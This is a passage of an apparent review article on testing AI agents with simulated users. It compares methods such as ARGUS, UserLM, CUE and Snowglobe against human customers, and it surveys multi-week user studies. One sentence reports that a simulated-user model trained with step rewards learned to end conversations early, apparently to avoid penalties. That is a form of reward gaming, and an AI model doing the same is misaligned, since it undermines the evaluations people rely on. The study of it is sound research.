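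Finally, a customer can take a shortcut that helps the agent, such as agreeing to whatever a struggling agent proposes. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case. The customer wants a double room in a guesthouse in the city centre, but will accept any central accommodation if there are no guesthouses. They should then ask for expensive places and choose the cheapest of those. The agent finds two expensive hotels, at £147 and £237, and the customer picks the cheaper one without first asking for somewhere expensive. The booking is correct, but the agent never had to respond to that request. Shortcuts like this raise the agent's score only if it would have failed the skipped step.

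### Successes with a faulty customer

Zheng and colleagues measure how often an agent's successes involve a simulated user that broke the rules. A language model applies 12 pass-or-fail checks to the user's behaviour, covering such things as invented facts, forgotten goals and premature disclosure. If the agent succeeds and the user passes every check, the conversation is a true positive (TP). If the agent succeeds and the user fails any check, it is a false positive (FP). The measure is

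false positive rate = FP / (TP + FP).

If an agent succeeds in 100 conversations and the user broke a rule in 60 of them, the rate is 60%. Statisticians would call this a false discovery rate, since the denominator of a false positive rate is usually false positives plus true negatives.

The highest rate in the study, 64.7%, came from UGST running on Qwen3-32B. UGST has a model keep a written record of the user's progress towards the goal. The study used τ³-bench's retail tasks and a set of travel and booking tasks adapted from MultiWOZ, an older collection of dialogues. Averaged over six models, the five existing methods had rates of 48.1% to 60.6%, while the team's own simulated user, also called ARGUS, had a rate of 33.6%.

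A false positive in this sense doesn't mean the agent would have failed with a well-behaved user. In another of the team's examples, a simulated customer sees a list of ten trains and, as most people would, simply books the one that arrives earliest. The instruction required the customer to ask first for trains after 05:28, which would have led to the same booking.

The 24.4% in Jain and Sandhu's study is also the share of successes in which the customer broke a rule. It is much lower, but the two teams used different models, tasks and checks. Neither figure is an estimate of how many successes are undeserved.

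Both also depend on a language model's judgment. Five members of the ARGUS team labelled 90 conversations, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.81 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.60 on violations of the user's constraints, which include premature disclosure and were the most common fault. The judge's agreement with people was 0.50 on whether the user had followed a conditional instruction correctly, and people's agreement with each other on this was 0.46.

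Jain and Sandhu could test their judge mechanically on the telecom tasks, because the recorded solutions list what the customer has to do on the phone. The customer missed one of these actions in 54 of 658 conversations. In 23 of those 54, the judge had passed the customer on every criterion.

### Keeping the goal outside the model

In most simulated users, a single model call has to recall the goal, track what remains and write the next message. Zheng and colleagues split up this work by reviving the agenda that Schatzmann and colleagues used in 2007. A model first converts the task instruction into a user profile and a list of tasks, with separate rules for what to do if something goes wrong. The tasks go onto a stack. At each turn, one model call updates the stack with four operations:

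- **Push** adds something that the user now has to deal with first.
- **Pop** removes the top item once it is finished.
- **Modify** changes an item when the agent's message triggers one of the rules.
- **Wait** leaves the stack alone.

A second call writes the message from the updated stack. In τ-bench, the customer Yusuf Rossi wants a backlit keyboard but will accept one without a backlight if the shop has no backlit model. ARGUS keeps that concession inactive until the agent reports that nothing matches.

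The team sorts the 12 checks into four groups and scores the result as the harmonic mean of the groups' pass rates, which pulls the score towards the weakest group. The following results are for the largest Qwen3 model, with τ²-bench's own simulated user as the comparison.

| Tasks | User's behaviour score, standard | User's behaviour score, ARGUS | Agent's success, standard | Agent's success, ARGUS |
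|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.1% | 91.3% | 50.4% | 64.4% |
| Airline | 75.1% | 87.0% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| Telecom | 71.9% | 80.0% | 34.7% | 48.6% |

The agent did better with the more faithful simulated user on the retail and telecom tasks and slightly worse on the airline tasks. If simulated users' mistakes mainly helped agents, correcting those mistakes should have lowered success in all three domains, so many of them evidently hinder the agent.

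Zheng and colleagues also trained smaller models to run ARGUS, first by imitation and then by rewarding each correct step. The rewards made the simulated user more accurate but also more likely to end conversations early. The team suggests the model learned to avoid further penalties by stopping.

An agenda needs goals that a program can write down as tasks. It suits someone who wants to exchange a keyboard, but is less suitable for a tourist who is still deciding what to see in Rome. The team acknowledges that it hasn't tested open-ended conversations.

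### Learning from real users

Another approach is to train a model to write like a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that assistants are poorly suited to playing users because developers train them to be clear, thorough and helpful. They trained their model, UserLM, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o summarised each user's goal, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to use that summary and the conversation so far to predict the user's next message and when the user would leave.

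To measure how well it predicts what people write, the team used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token xᵢ that the user actually wrote. Lower is better. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, the larger UserLM scored 7.4. The best model from outside the UserLM family scored 20.8.

The team also tested six behaviours, including whether the simulated user varies its opening messages, reveals its goal gradually, and sticks to that goal when the assistant suggests something else. By the team's measure, 94.6% of the words in UserLM's opening messages were distinct, compared with 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o.

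When UserLM replaced a prompted assistant as the simulated user, GPT-4o's success on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as the more realistic estimate. But a simulated user that explains the problem badly would also lower the assistant's score, so the drop alone doesn't show that UserLM behaves more like a person.

*RealUserSim* (2026) keeps the general-purpose model and changes its instructions. It extracts 7,275 profiles of how people behave from more than 14,000 WildChat conversations and gives them to the model that plays the user. It found that models without such profiles matched real users' style only 6–8% of the time, and that models given hand-written directions exaggerated them to unnatural extremes.

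Kantharuban and Mueller's method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), also produces written directions, but it can create new directions as well as copy those of a known user. To prepare the training data, they had four language models write their own replies at selected points in a real conversation. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the four, then compared these replies with the person's own and with other people's conversations, and described the differences as commands. A command might cover how the person reacts if the agent repeats a question.

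The trained system then works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns a conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the user's behaviour and style. Alternatively, a sampler generates a new list that resembles those of real users.
2. A decoder turns the numbers into commands.
3. A language model receives the commands, eight examples from similar conversations and the usual task instruction, and plays the user.

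Because the commands are ordinary text, they work with any language model that plays the user, without retraining.

### A comparison with people on τ²-bench

Kantharuban and Mueller tested these methods against 483 of the conversations people held for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using the same GPT-5.2 agent. They also tested USP, a model trained on real users' messages and profiles, and a method that generates personas with the program from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*.

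The agent succeeded with 61% of the people, and a language model attributed 21% of the failures to the person. The table gives the success rate with each simulated user, with the share of failures attributed to that user in brackets. UserLM and USP are themselves trained versions of Llama models, so each has only one result.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
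| No persona | 40% (35%) | 70% (29%) | 40% (9%) |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | 16% (44%) | 39% (53%) | 27% (88%) |
| RealUserSim | 18% (50%) | 50% (65%) | 29% (83%) |
| CUE | 26% (34%) | 70% (31%) | 73% (16%) |
| UserLM | 22% (75%) | – | – |
| USP | 7% (94%) | – | – |

In 11 of these 14 combinations, the agent succeeded less often with the simulated user than with people. Zhou and colleagues had described simulated users as an "easy mode" because the same agent did better with most general-purpose models playing the user than with people. Both results can be correct, because capable models with a plain instruction tend to make the tasks easier, while weak models and many methods for making simulated users more realistic make them harder.

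Simulated users can make tasks harder for the wrong reason. With RealUserSim on GPT-5.4 mini, the simulated customer caused 65% of the failures, or failures in about 33% of all conversations. People caused failures in about 8% of theirs. If we leave out failures that weren't the agent's fault, the agent's success rate is 74% with the simulated customer and 75% with people, so it apparently did about as well with both. This comparison is rough because different tasks are left out for each kind of customer.

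With Llama, the agent itself also did worse. The adjusted success rate was 53% without a persona and lower with most personas. A vague or inconsistent customer can lead an agent into mistakes that are then labeled as the agent's.

Most failures in conversations with UserLM appear to be UserLM's own, with 75% attributed to the customer it plays. It learned from short summaries of what users wanted, whereas a τ²-bench instruction contains exact details and conditional wishes. Its training data also come from people writing to ChatGPT, who may not be a good model for retail customers. These WildChat users wrote 113 words per turn on average, about nine times as many as the US participants in the experiment by Seshadri and colleagues.

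The 40% success rate for Gemini without a persona may be an error. The paper counts 212 cases in which the agent failed both with a person and with this simulated user, but 347 for Llama without a persona, whose success rate is also 40%. The lower count would fit a success rate nearer 70%. If that is the true figure, ten of the 14 combinations were harder for the agent than people were, and CUE's apparent advantage over the plain instruction on Gemini would probably disappear. On GPT-5.4 mini, CUE and the plain instruction gave the same success rate.

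The labels that assign blame are uncertain too. A researcher reviewed 300 of them and changed only one of the last hundred, but saw the model's answer before judging each one. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with human customers that they read, far above the 21% in Zhou and colleagues' study. The two studies used different agents, and Zhou and colleagues had already removed participants who didn't seem to be playing their roles properly.

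### Sounding human, matching success rates and ranking agents

A simulated user can sound more human and still give a less accurate estimate of an agent's success rate, as GPT-5.1's results on the User-Sim Index suggested. Kantharuban and Mueller showed a language model judge pairs of conversations, one with a person and one with a simulated customer, and asked it which customer was human. When GPT-5.4 mini played the customer without a persona, the judge almost always identified it. With the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the judge's accuracy was within 9 points of the 50% expected from guessing. But this more convincing version underestimated the agent's success rate by 22 points, while the version without a persona overestimated it by 9.

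The same gap appears on SimulatorArena, a benchmark based on sessions in which people worked with an AI assistant on mathematics or writing. For the writing sessions, a language model rates the finished document and the quality of the interaction from 1 to 10. Kantharuban and Mueller measured the average absolute difference between each simulated user's rating and the rating from the person it imitated.

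When GPT-5.4 mini simulated the user, the ratings of the interaction were off by 1.33 points for CUE and 1.39 for RealUserSim. Two people doing the same task differed by 0.87 to 1.50 points, so both methods were about as close as another person would be. Both methods did worse on the document, where the ratings were off by 2.21 points for CUE and 5.80 for RealUserSim, while two people differed by only 0.85 to 1.48. A language model gave all these ratings, so they don't show whether the users themselves would have been equally satisfied.

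A simulated user can match people's overall success rate but fail in different conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller gave CUE a representation of each person's conversation and had it attempt the same task. They compared its passes and failures with the person's using macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. CUE scored 0.57 with GPT-5.4 mini and 0.62 with Gemini, while random guessing at similar success rates would score about 0.5. CUE is therefore much less useful for predicting how an agent will do with a particular person than for estimating an average.

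A company choosing between agents needs a simulated user that ranks them correctly. Tests with a simulated user can misstate both agents' success rates and still rank the better agent first. They can also rank the worse agent first even when both estimates are close. For example, if two agents would succeed with 70% and 60% of real customers but the tests estimate 65% and 66%, each estimate is within 6 points of the true rate, yet the ranking is wrong.

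Nobody has shown that these repairs improve rankings. Kantharuban and Mueller say they didn't test this, and the τ-bench experiments by Jain and Sandhu and by Zheng and colleagues each used a single agent. Premature disclosure could affect rankings much more than its small effect on GPT-5.5's score suggests. An agent that asks customers what they want would do better than one that guesses when people mention a preference only if asked, but a simulated customer who volunteers everything will make the two agents look equally good.

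## Studies of people using agents, from one session to several months

The people who role-played τ-bench's customers had a few minutes with the agent and a goal someone else had written. When people use an agent on tasks they care about, researchers can also see things that most benchmarks barely record: what goals people bring, how much work it takes to correct the agent, whether people come to trust it, and whether they give up on it.

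The drawback is that there is usually no correct answer to compare the result with. When someone plans their own holiday, for example, no database holds the right itinerary. Researchers therefore rely heavily on self-report, meaning what participants say about their own experience.

### One session with an agent

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator (from OpenAI) and Manus, both of which can control a web browser. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. In an hour-long video call, each of them attempted two tasks of 20 minutes while thinking aloud. The tasks came from a set of three:

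- plan a three-day holiday, including flights and somewhere to stay
- make slides for a ten-minute talk that they would be willing to give
- work out how best to spend $2,000 on their personal or professional development

Participants then rated the agent on the System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus | p-value of the difference |
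|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 | 0.043 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 | 0.184 |
| Slides | 69.8 | 90.6 | 0.012 |

Each average comes from only 9 to 13 people. With three comparisons, a cautious threshold for significance would be 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and only the difference on slides meets it. That difference may have arisen because presentation websites often blocked Operator, perhaps as a suspected bot.

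The scores are high given that 14 of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a blocked website. Operator generally froze without an error message, so some people blamed their computer or themselves, and one said afterwards, "I didn't realize it was failing." Participants often spoke warmly of the agents even when tasks failed. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may partly explain this, although they also believe that people saw real value in the agents.

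The recordings are more informative about intent than the scores. One participant said of the agent, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it." A participant complained that it had never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza. Another asked for slides about bats and received a series of photographs with hardly any text, which only an expert could have presented. Many wanted to choose their own flights because frequent-flyer miles, stops and departure times affected each other in ways they found hard to put into a prompt.

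Corrections could also take more effort than the original request. One participant felt that getting the agent to remove a block of text took longer than creating the other seven slides. Several thought starting again would be quicker than asking for changes. A test that scores only the finished slides would not measure this effort.

Shome and colleagues didn't ask anyone to do the tasks without an agent, so their results don't show whether the agents helped. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of AI tool, GitHub Copilot and OpenHands. Copilot suggests code and answers questions while the programmer does the rest, whereas OpenHands is an agent that edits files, runs programs and fixes its own errors. The 20 participants were students who regularly used Copilot. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, so a current agent would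 probably do better.

The students spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task. Some tasks were to collect and analyse data from the web, and others were to add a feature to existing software or fix a bug. The team chose problems that existing agents couldn't solve alone, so that the student's contribution would matter.

Students produced a correct solution 60% of the time with the agent and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02). For correct solutions, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. The 12.5 minutes cover reading the agent's output and writing the next message, but not waiting for it to work. With waiting included, the average was 27.9 minutes.

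These average times come from few correct solutions. The published error margins are consistent with each student doing one task with each tool, which would mean twelve correct solutions with the agent and five with Copilot. The averages also cover different problems, because no student solved either data-analysis problem with Copilot.

The students solved more problems with the agent, but they weren't significantly more satisfied with it (p = 0.26). They said it required less mental effort and let them do things they couldn't have done before. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, and many would still prefer to use Copilot in future. One student asked the agent why it had created ten files with more than 1,000 lines each, and another asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file.

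The students typically pasted the researchers' instructions into the tool, so the 60% measures how often they achieved the researchers' goals. Their doubts about code they didn't understand may better reflect their own goals, since a programmer usually has to maintain the code.

### Longer studies and what their systems do

A single session can't show whether people would stop using an agent or learn to work around its weaknesses. Several studies have followed people for longer, but most of them tested systems that only talk.

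The exception is *Working Through Representation* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven experienced agent users a program called MalleableSpace for three months. The program is a large canvas for notes, documents and web pages, which both the user and agents can rearrange. Participants used it for their own work, and some of their agents also changed things outside it, such as a library of research papers and a software project's code.

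*MindfulAgents* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that writes guided meditations and reads them aloud, but doesn't act on the user's accounts or files. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes PAIR, which discusses upsetting or pleasant events with users and suggests ways to handle them. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) describes PITCH, which asks users each morning about their plans and each evening how the day went. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) tested a chatbot that keeps a profile of the user and a memory of past conversations.

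*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant that decides when and how to offer help without being asked. The assistant learned from 1,000 simulated people, then adapted to each real user from simple feedback. The 34 participants judged it in scenarios like those that arise on a phone, so its mistakes didn't interrupt their daily lives.

| System | What it does | People analysed | Length | Comparison |
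|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalleableSpace | Acts on notes, files and code | 7 | 3 months | None |
| MindfulAgents | Writes meditations | 62 | 4 weeks | Less personalised version, assigned at random |
| PAIR | Converses | 19 | 14 days | None |
| PITCH | Converses | 12 | 14 days | Two versions, used by everyone in random order |
| Chatbot with memory | Converses | 4 | 5 days | None |
| Preference-learning assistant | Offers help in scenarios | 34 | Several sessions | Versions without the training |

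HorizonBench's survey of preferences lasted 13 weeks, but its participants had no agent to use. None of these studies combines an agent that acts for the user, several weeks of use and a comparison group. The best evidence about long-term use therefore comes from systems whose mistakes have minor consequences. Trust may develop quite differently with an agent that books flights, because a wrong booking costs the user money, whereas a user can ignore bad advice about stress.

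### Four weeks with a personalised or a static app

In the MindfulAgents study, all participants spent the first two weeks on the same meditation course and had to finish at least 11 of its 14 lessons. For the next two weeks they could meditate as much or as little as they liked without affecting their pay. The static version of the app picked a ready-made script to match the user's chosen goal, such as relieving stress. The personalised version wrote a new script each time, based on the user's mood, goal, preferred technique, past sessions and an optional chat about how they were.

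The personalised group averaged 0.94 sessions a day and the static group 0.40 (p = 0.002). The published totals suggest a smaller but still clear gap. The 29 people in the personalised group completed 425 sessions and the 33 in the static group completed 279, or about 1.05 and 0.60 sessions per person per day over 14 days.

Of the 91 people who joined, 24 didn't finish enough lessons, three had technical problems and two dropped out. Most of these losses came before the two groups' apps differed, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. But they limit who the result applies to, since the people who remained had already kept up a course for two weeks, and 84% had meditated before the study.

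It is less clear which part of the personalised app made the difference. The app offered new material every time, let users talk to it, and kept a record of earlier sessions. Users also entered their mood and goal before each meditation, so the app didn't have to learn much about them. The gap between the groups should have widened over the two weeks if users were mainly drawn to the app's growing record of them, and narrowed if they were drawn to its novelty. Wu and colleagues found no significant change in either direction, although two weeks is a short time in which to detect one.

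The ratings didn't match the usage figures. Both groups gave their app an average usability score of 75.5 out of 100, and the personalised group's satisfaction ratings were higher than the static group's, but not significantly. In an earlier lab study, however, 13 people tried three versions of the app one after another, and 11 ranked the static one last. People who have used only one version can't compare it with the others, so separate ratings may miss a preference that a direct comparison would reveal.

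The personalised group also improved more on a mindfulness questionnaire (p = 0.023), though not on mood, anxiety or sleep. The group's more frequent use is good evidence of serving intent, because people who install a meditation app generally want to meditate regularly, and most fail to. For other agents, frequent use could be a bad sign, since a traveller who returns to a booking agent four times in one evening may be trying to fix the first booking.

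### Why ratings rose in the 14-day study

PAIR's 19 users completed 1,093 sessions in two weeks, about four a day each. They rated the helpfulness of each conversation from 1 to 7 after it ended, and the average rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Over the same period, the accounts they gave at the start of each session became 3.37% shorter per day. At that rate, an account on day 14 would be 36% shorter than one on day 1 (0.9663¹³ ≈ 0.64).

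One explanation is that the agent learned about its users. Each evening, PAIR summarizes the person's recurring concerns, their corrections and which advice worked, and it uses the summary in later conversations. Someone who has already described a difficult flatmate doesn't need to do so again, which would explain the shorter accounts and the better ratings.

But other measures that should have improved with such learning didn't reliably improve. PAIR also estimated how pleasant or unpleasant each user was feeling, and the error in these estimates showed no significant trend over the two weeks. Users' ratings of how well it understood them rose by an estimated 0.16 points, which wasn't significant either. Some users complained that PAIR had forgotten their corrections.

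The users may instead have learned how to talk to the agent. In interviews, nine of the 19 described changing their wording or approach. One toned down her language because PAIR exaggerated her feelings, while another began stating their emotions outright because PAIR's first reading of them was too flat. A third kept the opening short, knowing PAIR would ask questions. Such changes would have improved the conversations even if the agent had remembered nothing.

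A shorter message can also mean that the user has lost interest. One participant began sharing less after receiving repetitive advice. Users also chose which events to discuss in just over half of the sessions, so they may have learned to bring PAIR the problems it handled well, even though the number of sessions per day didn't change.

A further possibility is that less satisfied people left. Quan and colleagues recruited 24 people and analysed the 19 who stayed. If the same 19 people supplied the ratings in both weeks, the five departures didn't raise the second week's average simply by removing low scores from it. They could still make the trend misleading if those five people were becoming less satisfied. For example, suppose all 24 would have averaged 4.94 in the first week, and the five who left would have given PAIR a 3 in the second. Counting each person equally, the second week's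 average would be

(19 × 5.14 + 5 × 3) / 24 = 4.69,

and the ratings would have fallen.

To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to PAIR or to an identical version whose memory is erased every night. Both groups could learn how to talk to the agent, but only PAIR could learn about its users across days. If ratings rose by 0.20 points with memory and 0.15 without, memory would account for about 0.05 points, and most of the improvement would have come from users learning how to talk to the agent or from growing familiarity.

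The researchers would also need to collect and compare final ratings from everyone, including people who stopped using the app. Otherwise, a version that lost its dissatisfied users would look better than one that kept them.

Even this comparison wouldn't fully separate the two kinds of learning, because they can depend on each other. People who trust the agent to remember may write less precisely, and then need its memory more. Erasing the memory for half of the first group near the end would show how much they had come to rely on it. If their ratings fell below those of people who never had the memory, the agent had made them worse at managing without its memory.

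The lack of a comparison group also makes PAIR's emotional results hard to interpret. People's ratings of how pleasant they felt rose by 1.34 points on a nine-point scale in sessions that began with a low mood, and fell by 0.11 in sessions that began with a high mood. PAIR may have comforted people who were upset, but moods also tend to return to normal by themselves, so some of these users might have felt better without it.

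### Dropout and disengagement

The chatbot with memory lost a larger share of its users. Seven people agreed to talk to it for about ten minutes a day for five days, and three left after the first day. All four who finished said it felt personal because it recalled earlier conversations, but three of them found its answers long and generic.

Seven people began the study, and the four who finished all praised the chatbot's memory. The other three left before the chatbot could remember much, so their leaving isn't evidence against its memory. It does suggest that an assistant that improves with use has to be worth using before it improves. Westhäußer and colleagues recognise this problem and propose asking new users about themselves at the start.

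The preference-learning assistant is trained in simulation to address the same problem. Participants more often preferred its responses to those of versions without that training, and they reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted to them over several sessions. The preference is better evidence that the training helped than the rise in trust and comfort, since people can also become comfortable with an assistant that never changes.

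People can also disengage from an agent while still using it. PITCH's 12 users had 336 conversations, or two a day each for 14 days. Attendance looks perfect, but this count doesn't show how users responded to PITCH or where it failed. When Abbas and colleagues read the conversations, they found some users resisting PITCH's suggestions or disengaging from it, and others accepting suggestions or negotiating over them. They also faulted PITCH for being rigid, moving on too soon and promising more than it could do.

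Payment makes attendance harder to interpret. PAIR's users could earn up to $80, depending partly on how many days they completed, so someone who found PAIR useless might have continued for the money. In the free-practice weeks of the MindfulAgents study, by contrast, participants earned nothing for extra sessions.

### Three months of people's own work

All seven MalleableSpace users stayed for the full three months, even though they had no assigned tasks or minimum amount of use. But the researchers paid for their agent subscriptions, met them every week for an hour or two, and changed the program in response to their complaints. People with that much support may well stay with a product they would otherwise abandon.

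The study shows how a person's goal develops over a long piece of work, which shorter studies can't show. One participant asked an agent to group findings from a set of interviews by theme. After seeing the categories, the participant decided they were too loose and worked with the agent to reduce them to three. The participant needed to see the first grouping to find out what they wanted, so it wasn't a failure in the usual sense. A benchmark with a single correct grouping would have marked either the first or the second as wrong.

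Another participant abandoned an early structure because it restricted their thinking, and left the material disorganized until they thought of a better arrangement. An agent that tidied the canvas without asking would have interfered with their thinking.

Some of the correction work arose because participants had to carry information between the canvas and their usual tools by hand in the first weeks, and had little to do with the agent's understanding. One participant re-uploaded papers that were already in their reference library. Another developed proposals on the canvas and then had to copy them to a separate coding agent. The researchers responded by letting participants connect their own agents from the fourth week. One of these agents later added newly found papers to the library, and another changed the software based on decisions made on the canvas.

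These changes make it impossible to say how much participants adapted their habits to the agent and how much the program adapted to them. To protect participants' privacy, Chen, Ling and colleagues also looked only at work that participants chose to share, and participants may have been less inclined to share drafts that an agent had ruined. The study gives detailed examples of agents serving people's intent but doesn't measure how often they did.

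### Satisfaction, success, time and regret

The coding study measured satisfaction, task success and time for the same students, and the agent didn't clearly improve all three. With the agent, students produced correct solutions more than twice as often and spent half as much of their own time on them. But those solutions took slightly longer from start to finish, and the students weren't significantly more satisfied.

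Satisfaction ratings capture problems that other measures miss, such as tedious corrections or an irritating manner. They are weakest when users can't see what went wrong, as when Operator froze and people assumed it was still working. Users' sense of being understood is also a poor guide to whether the agent understood them. PAIR's users rated how well it understood them, and these ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of its estimates of their emotions (between −0.01 and 0.10). However, 96% of the ratings were 5 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with any measure, and users never saw the numerical estimates. Still, a developer who relied on those ratings would not have learned that PAIR often misjudged how strongly people felt.

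Users' corrections may be more useful than their ratings. PAIR asked for a correction whenever someone rated its understanding at 4 or below. People felt slightly worse after the conversations they corrected and better after the others, although their moods were similar at the start of both. In their corrections, users also identified what went wrong, such as PAIR misreading an emotion, forgetting a fact or offering advice when they wanted reassurance.

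Task success is the best measure when someone can define success independently, for example by checking whether a program does what the instructions require. When people pursue their own goals, usually only the user can define success, so measuring it becomes another kind of self-report. Asking people to write down what they want beforehand would help a little, but the participant who had to see the first set of themes before choosing the second couldn't have written down the right answer in advance.

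Time saved is easy to measure but can be misleading. The students' 12.5 minutes are a real saving if they can do other work while the agent runs, but one of them described "just kind of sitting there". The saving can also disappear later if nobody understands the ten new files. And time saved doesn't measure whether the agent did what the user wanted, since an agent can book the wrong flight as quickly as the right one.

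Later regret is probably the measure closest to intent, because by then people know what they received. The traveller who hates early flights might rate an agent highly on the evening it books her 6:10 departure, then regret the booking when she has to get up for it. These studies contain little evidence of later regret. The nearest is PAIR's evening question about whether users had tried its earlier advice. In 24 of the 44 answers, users reported trying it with a good result. In five the results were partial or mixed, in eight users hadn't tried it, in four they had already intended to do what PAIR suggested, and in three they couldn't remember. Some of the users who reported a good result might have found a good solution without PAIR.

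A study of an agent that acts could go further by counting the bookings people cancel, the purchases they return and the code they undo, then asking a month later whether they would make the same choice again. Regret is an imperfect measure, because people may regret a good choice after bad luck, such as rain on a holiday, and won't regret missing a better hotel if they never heard of it. People also regret choices they make themselves, so the study would have to randomly assign tasks to the agent or the user and compare how often users regretted the results.

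## Whether test results predict outcomes in deployment

A company with two versions of an agent wants to know which will serve its customers better after release. To find out whether a test can predict this, someone has to test both versions, let real customers use them, and compare the test results with how well each version served those customers.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) comes close to checking whether test results predict outcomes in deployment. It describes how Nubank, a digital bank, used simulated customers to choose between versions of the agents that handle card requests in Brazil, and what happened when the bank tried the chosen versions on real customers.

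### How Nubank screens a new version

Nubank's first agent, Card Delivery, dealt with the delivery of cards. Its successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of card requests. The team tested both with Snowglobe, a simulator made by the company Guardrails AI. Screening works like this:

1. Snowglobe receives a description of the agent, its tools and, optionally, past conversations. From these it works out what customers might want and invents customers with different problems and styles of writing.
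2. Each simulated customer chats with the agent and reacts to its replies.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator intercepts the call and makes up a result. If the agent looks up a delivery, for example, the simulator returns an invented tracking record, and it has to return the same record if the agent looks again.
4. A language model judges each conversation against pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the agent transferred the customer to a human unnecessarily.
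5. The team compares the new version's failure rate with that of the current version on the same mix of simulated customers. If the new version meets a criterion set in advance, it can go on to a live A/B test. Otherwise, the team revises or reconsiders it.

Unlike τ-bench, Snowglobe keeps no database to check at the end, so the result depends on the judge. Because it also invents the tools' outputs, it doesn't test the bank's own systems. If a real tool failed to save a customer's new address, the simulation wouldn't reveal it.

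### Simulated and real scores for four versions

The team checked the simulator on four versions of Card Delivery that Nubank had already released. GPT-4.1 mini judged 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each version on five criteria, including whether the agent handled card replacements properly and kept its replies short. The table shows the average failure rate. The last row comes from a simpler simulator, in which one language model played the customer and another invented the tools' results.

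| Customers | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
| Simpler simulator | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% |

The Snowglobe scores and the real ones have a correlation of r = 0.74. The team also reports Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

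Four versions make six pairs. Snowglobe put five of the pairs in the right order and swapped versions 1 and 3, so its τ was (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The simpler simulator got only two pairs right, so its τ was −0.33, and it rated the best version worst.

Four versions are too few to establish a correlation. Of the 24 ways to rank them, four have at most one pair out of order, so a random ranking would do as well as Snowglobe one time in six. The r of 0.74 is also inconclusive, because two unrelated, normally distributed sets of four scores would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 26% of the time.

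Snowglobe's results look somewhat better if we compare each version only with the one before it, which is all that screening requires. Snowglobe correctly ranked version 2 below version 1, version 3 above version 2, and version 4 above version 3. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Snowglobe was less accurate about the size of the differences, estimating that version 2 was 22.5 points worse than version 1 when the real difference was 2.9 points.

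The same model judged both the simulated and the real conversations, so r and τ measure only how closely its verdicts on the two sets agree. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the versions with better verdicts solved more customers' problems. To test that, Nubank's team would have to compare the simulated scores with customers' own outcomes under each version.

### Simulated customers who write too much

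Nubank's real customers wrote a median of 19 words per conversation, compared with 111 for simulated ones. Among the simulated customers, 22.4% wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 89.0% of the real ones. About a quarter of real customers sent a single message, while the median simulated customer sent six.

Alcobaça and colleagues reply that a screening test only has to show whether a new version is better or worse than the current one when the difference is large enough to affect the decision. It doesn't have to replicate production, and live tests can measure the smaller differences.

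This is a good reply if the extra words help or hurt both versions equally. They may not. As with premature disclosure, a simulated customer who volunteers everything hides the advantage of a version that asks better questions. The simulation could even penalise that version for asking unnecessary questions. This simulator is therefore most likely to mislead when it is used to test changes to how an agent asks for information.

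### The two live tests

Nubank measured two outcomes with real customers. The self-service rate is the share of support sessions that customers completed with the agent without asking for a human. The transactional net promoter score (tNPS) comes from a survey after the conversation that asks whether the customer would recommend the service:

tNPS = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors.

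By convention, promoters answer 9 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and detractors answer 6 or less. With 60% promoters and 25% detractors, for example, the score is 35.

The first live test compared the new Card Management agent with the old Card Delivery agent. In the second, the bank replaced the language model inside Card Management with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The table shows the changes with their 95% confidence intervals.

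| New version and its comparison | Self-service rate | tNPS |
|---|---|---|
| Card Management, compared with Card Delivery | +4.90 points (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57) |
| Card Management with Qwen3.5, compared with the previous model | +8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55) |

The improvement in the first test is hard to doubt, but its cause is less clear because the two agents differ in scope. Suppose 10% of customers ask for something that only Card Management can do, and Card Delivery passes them all to a human. If Card Management settles half of those requests, that alone would raise the self-service rate by 5 points, enough to account for the whole gain.

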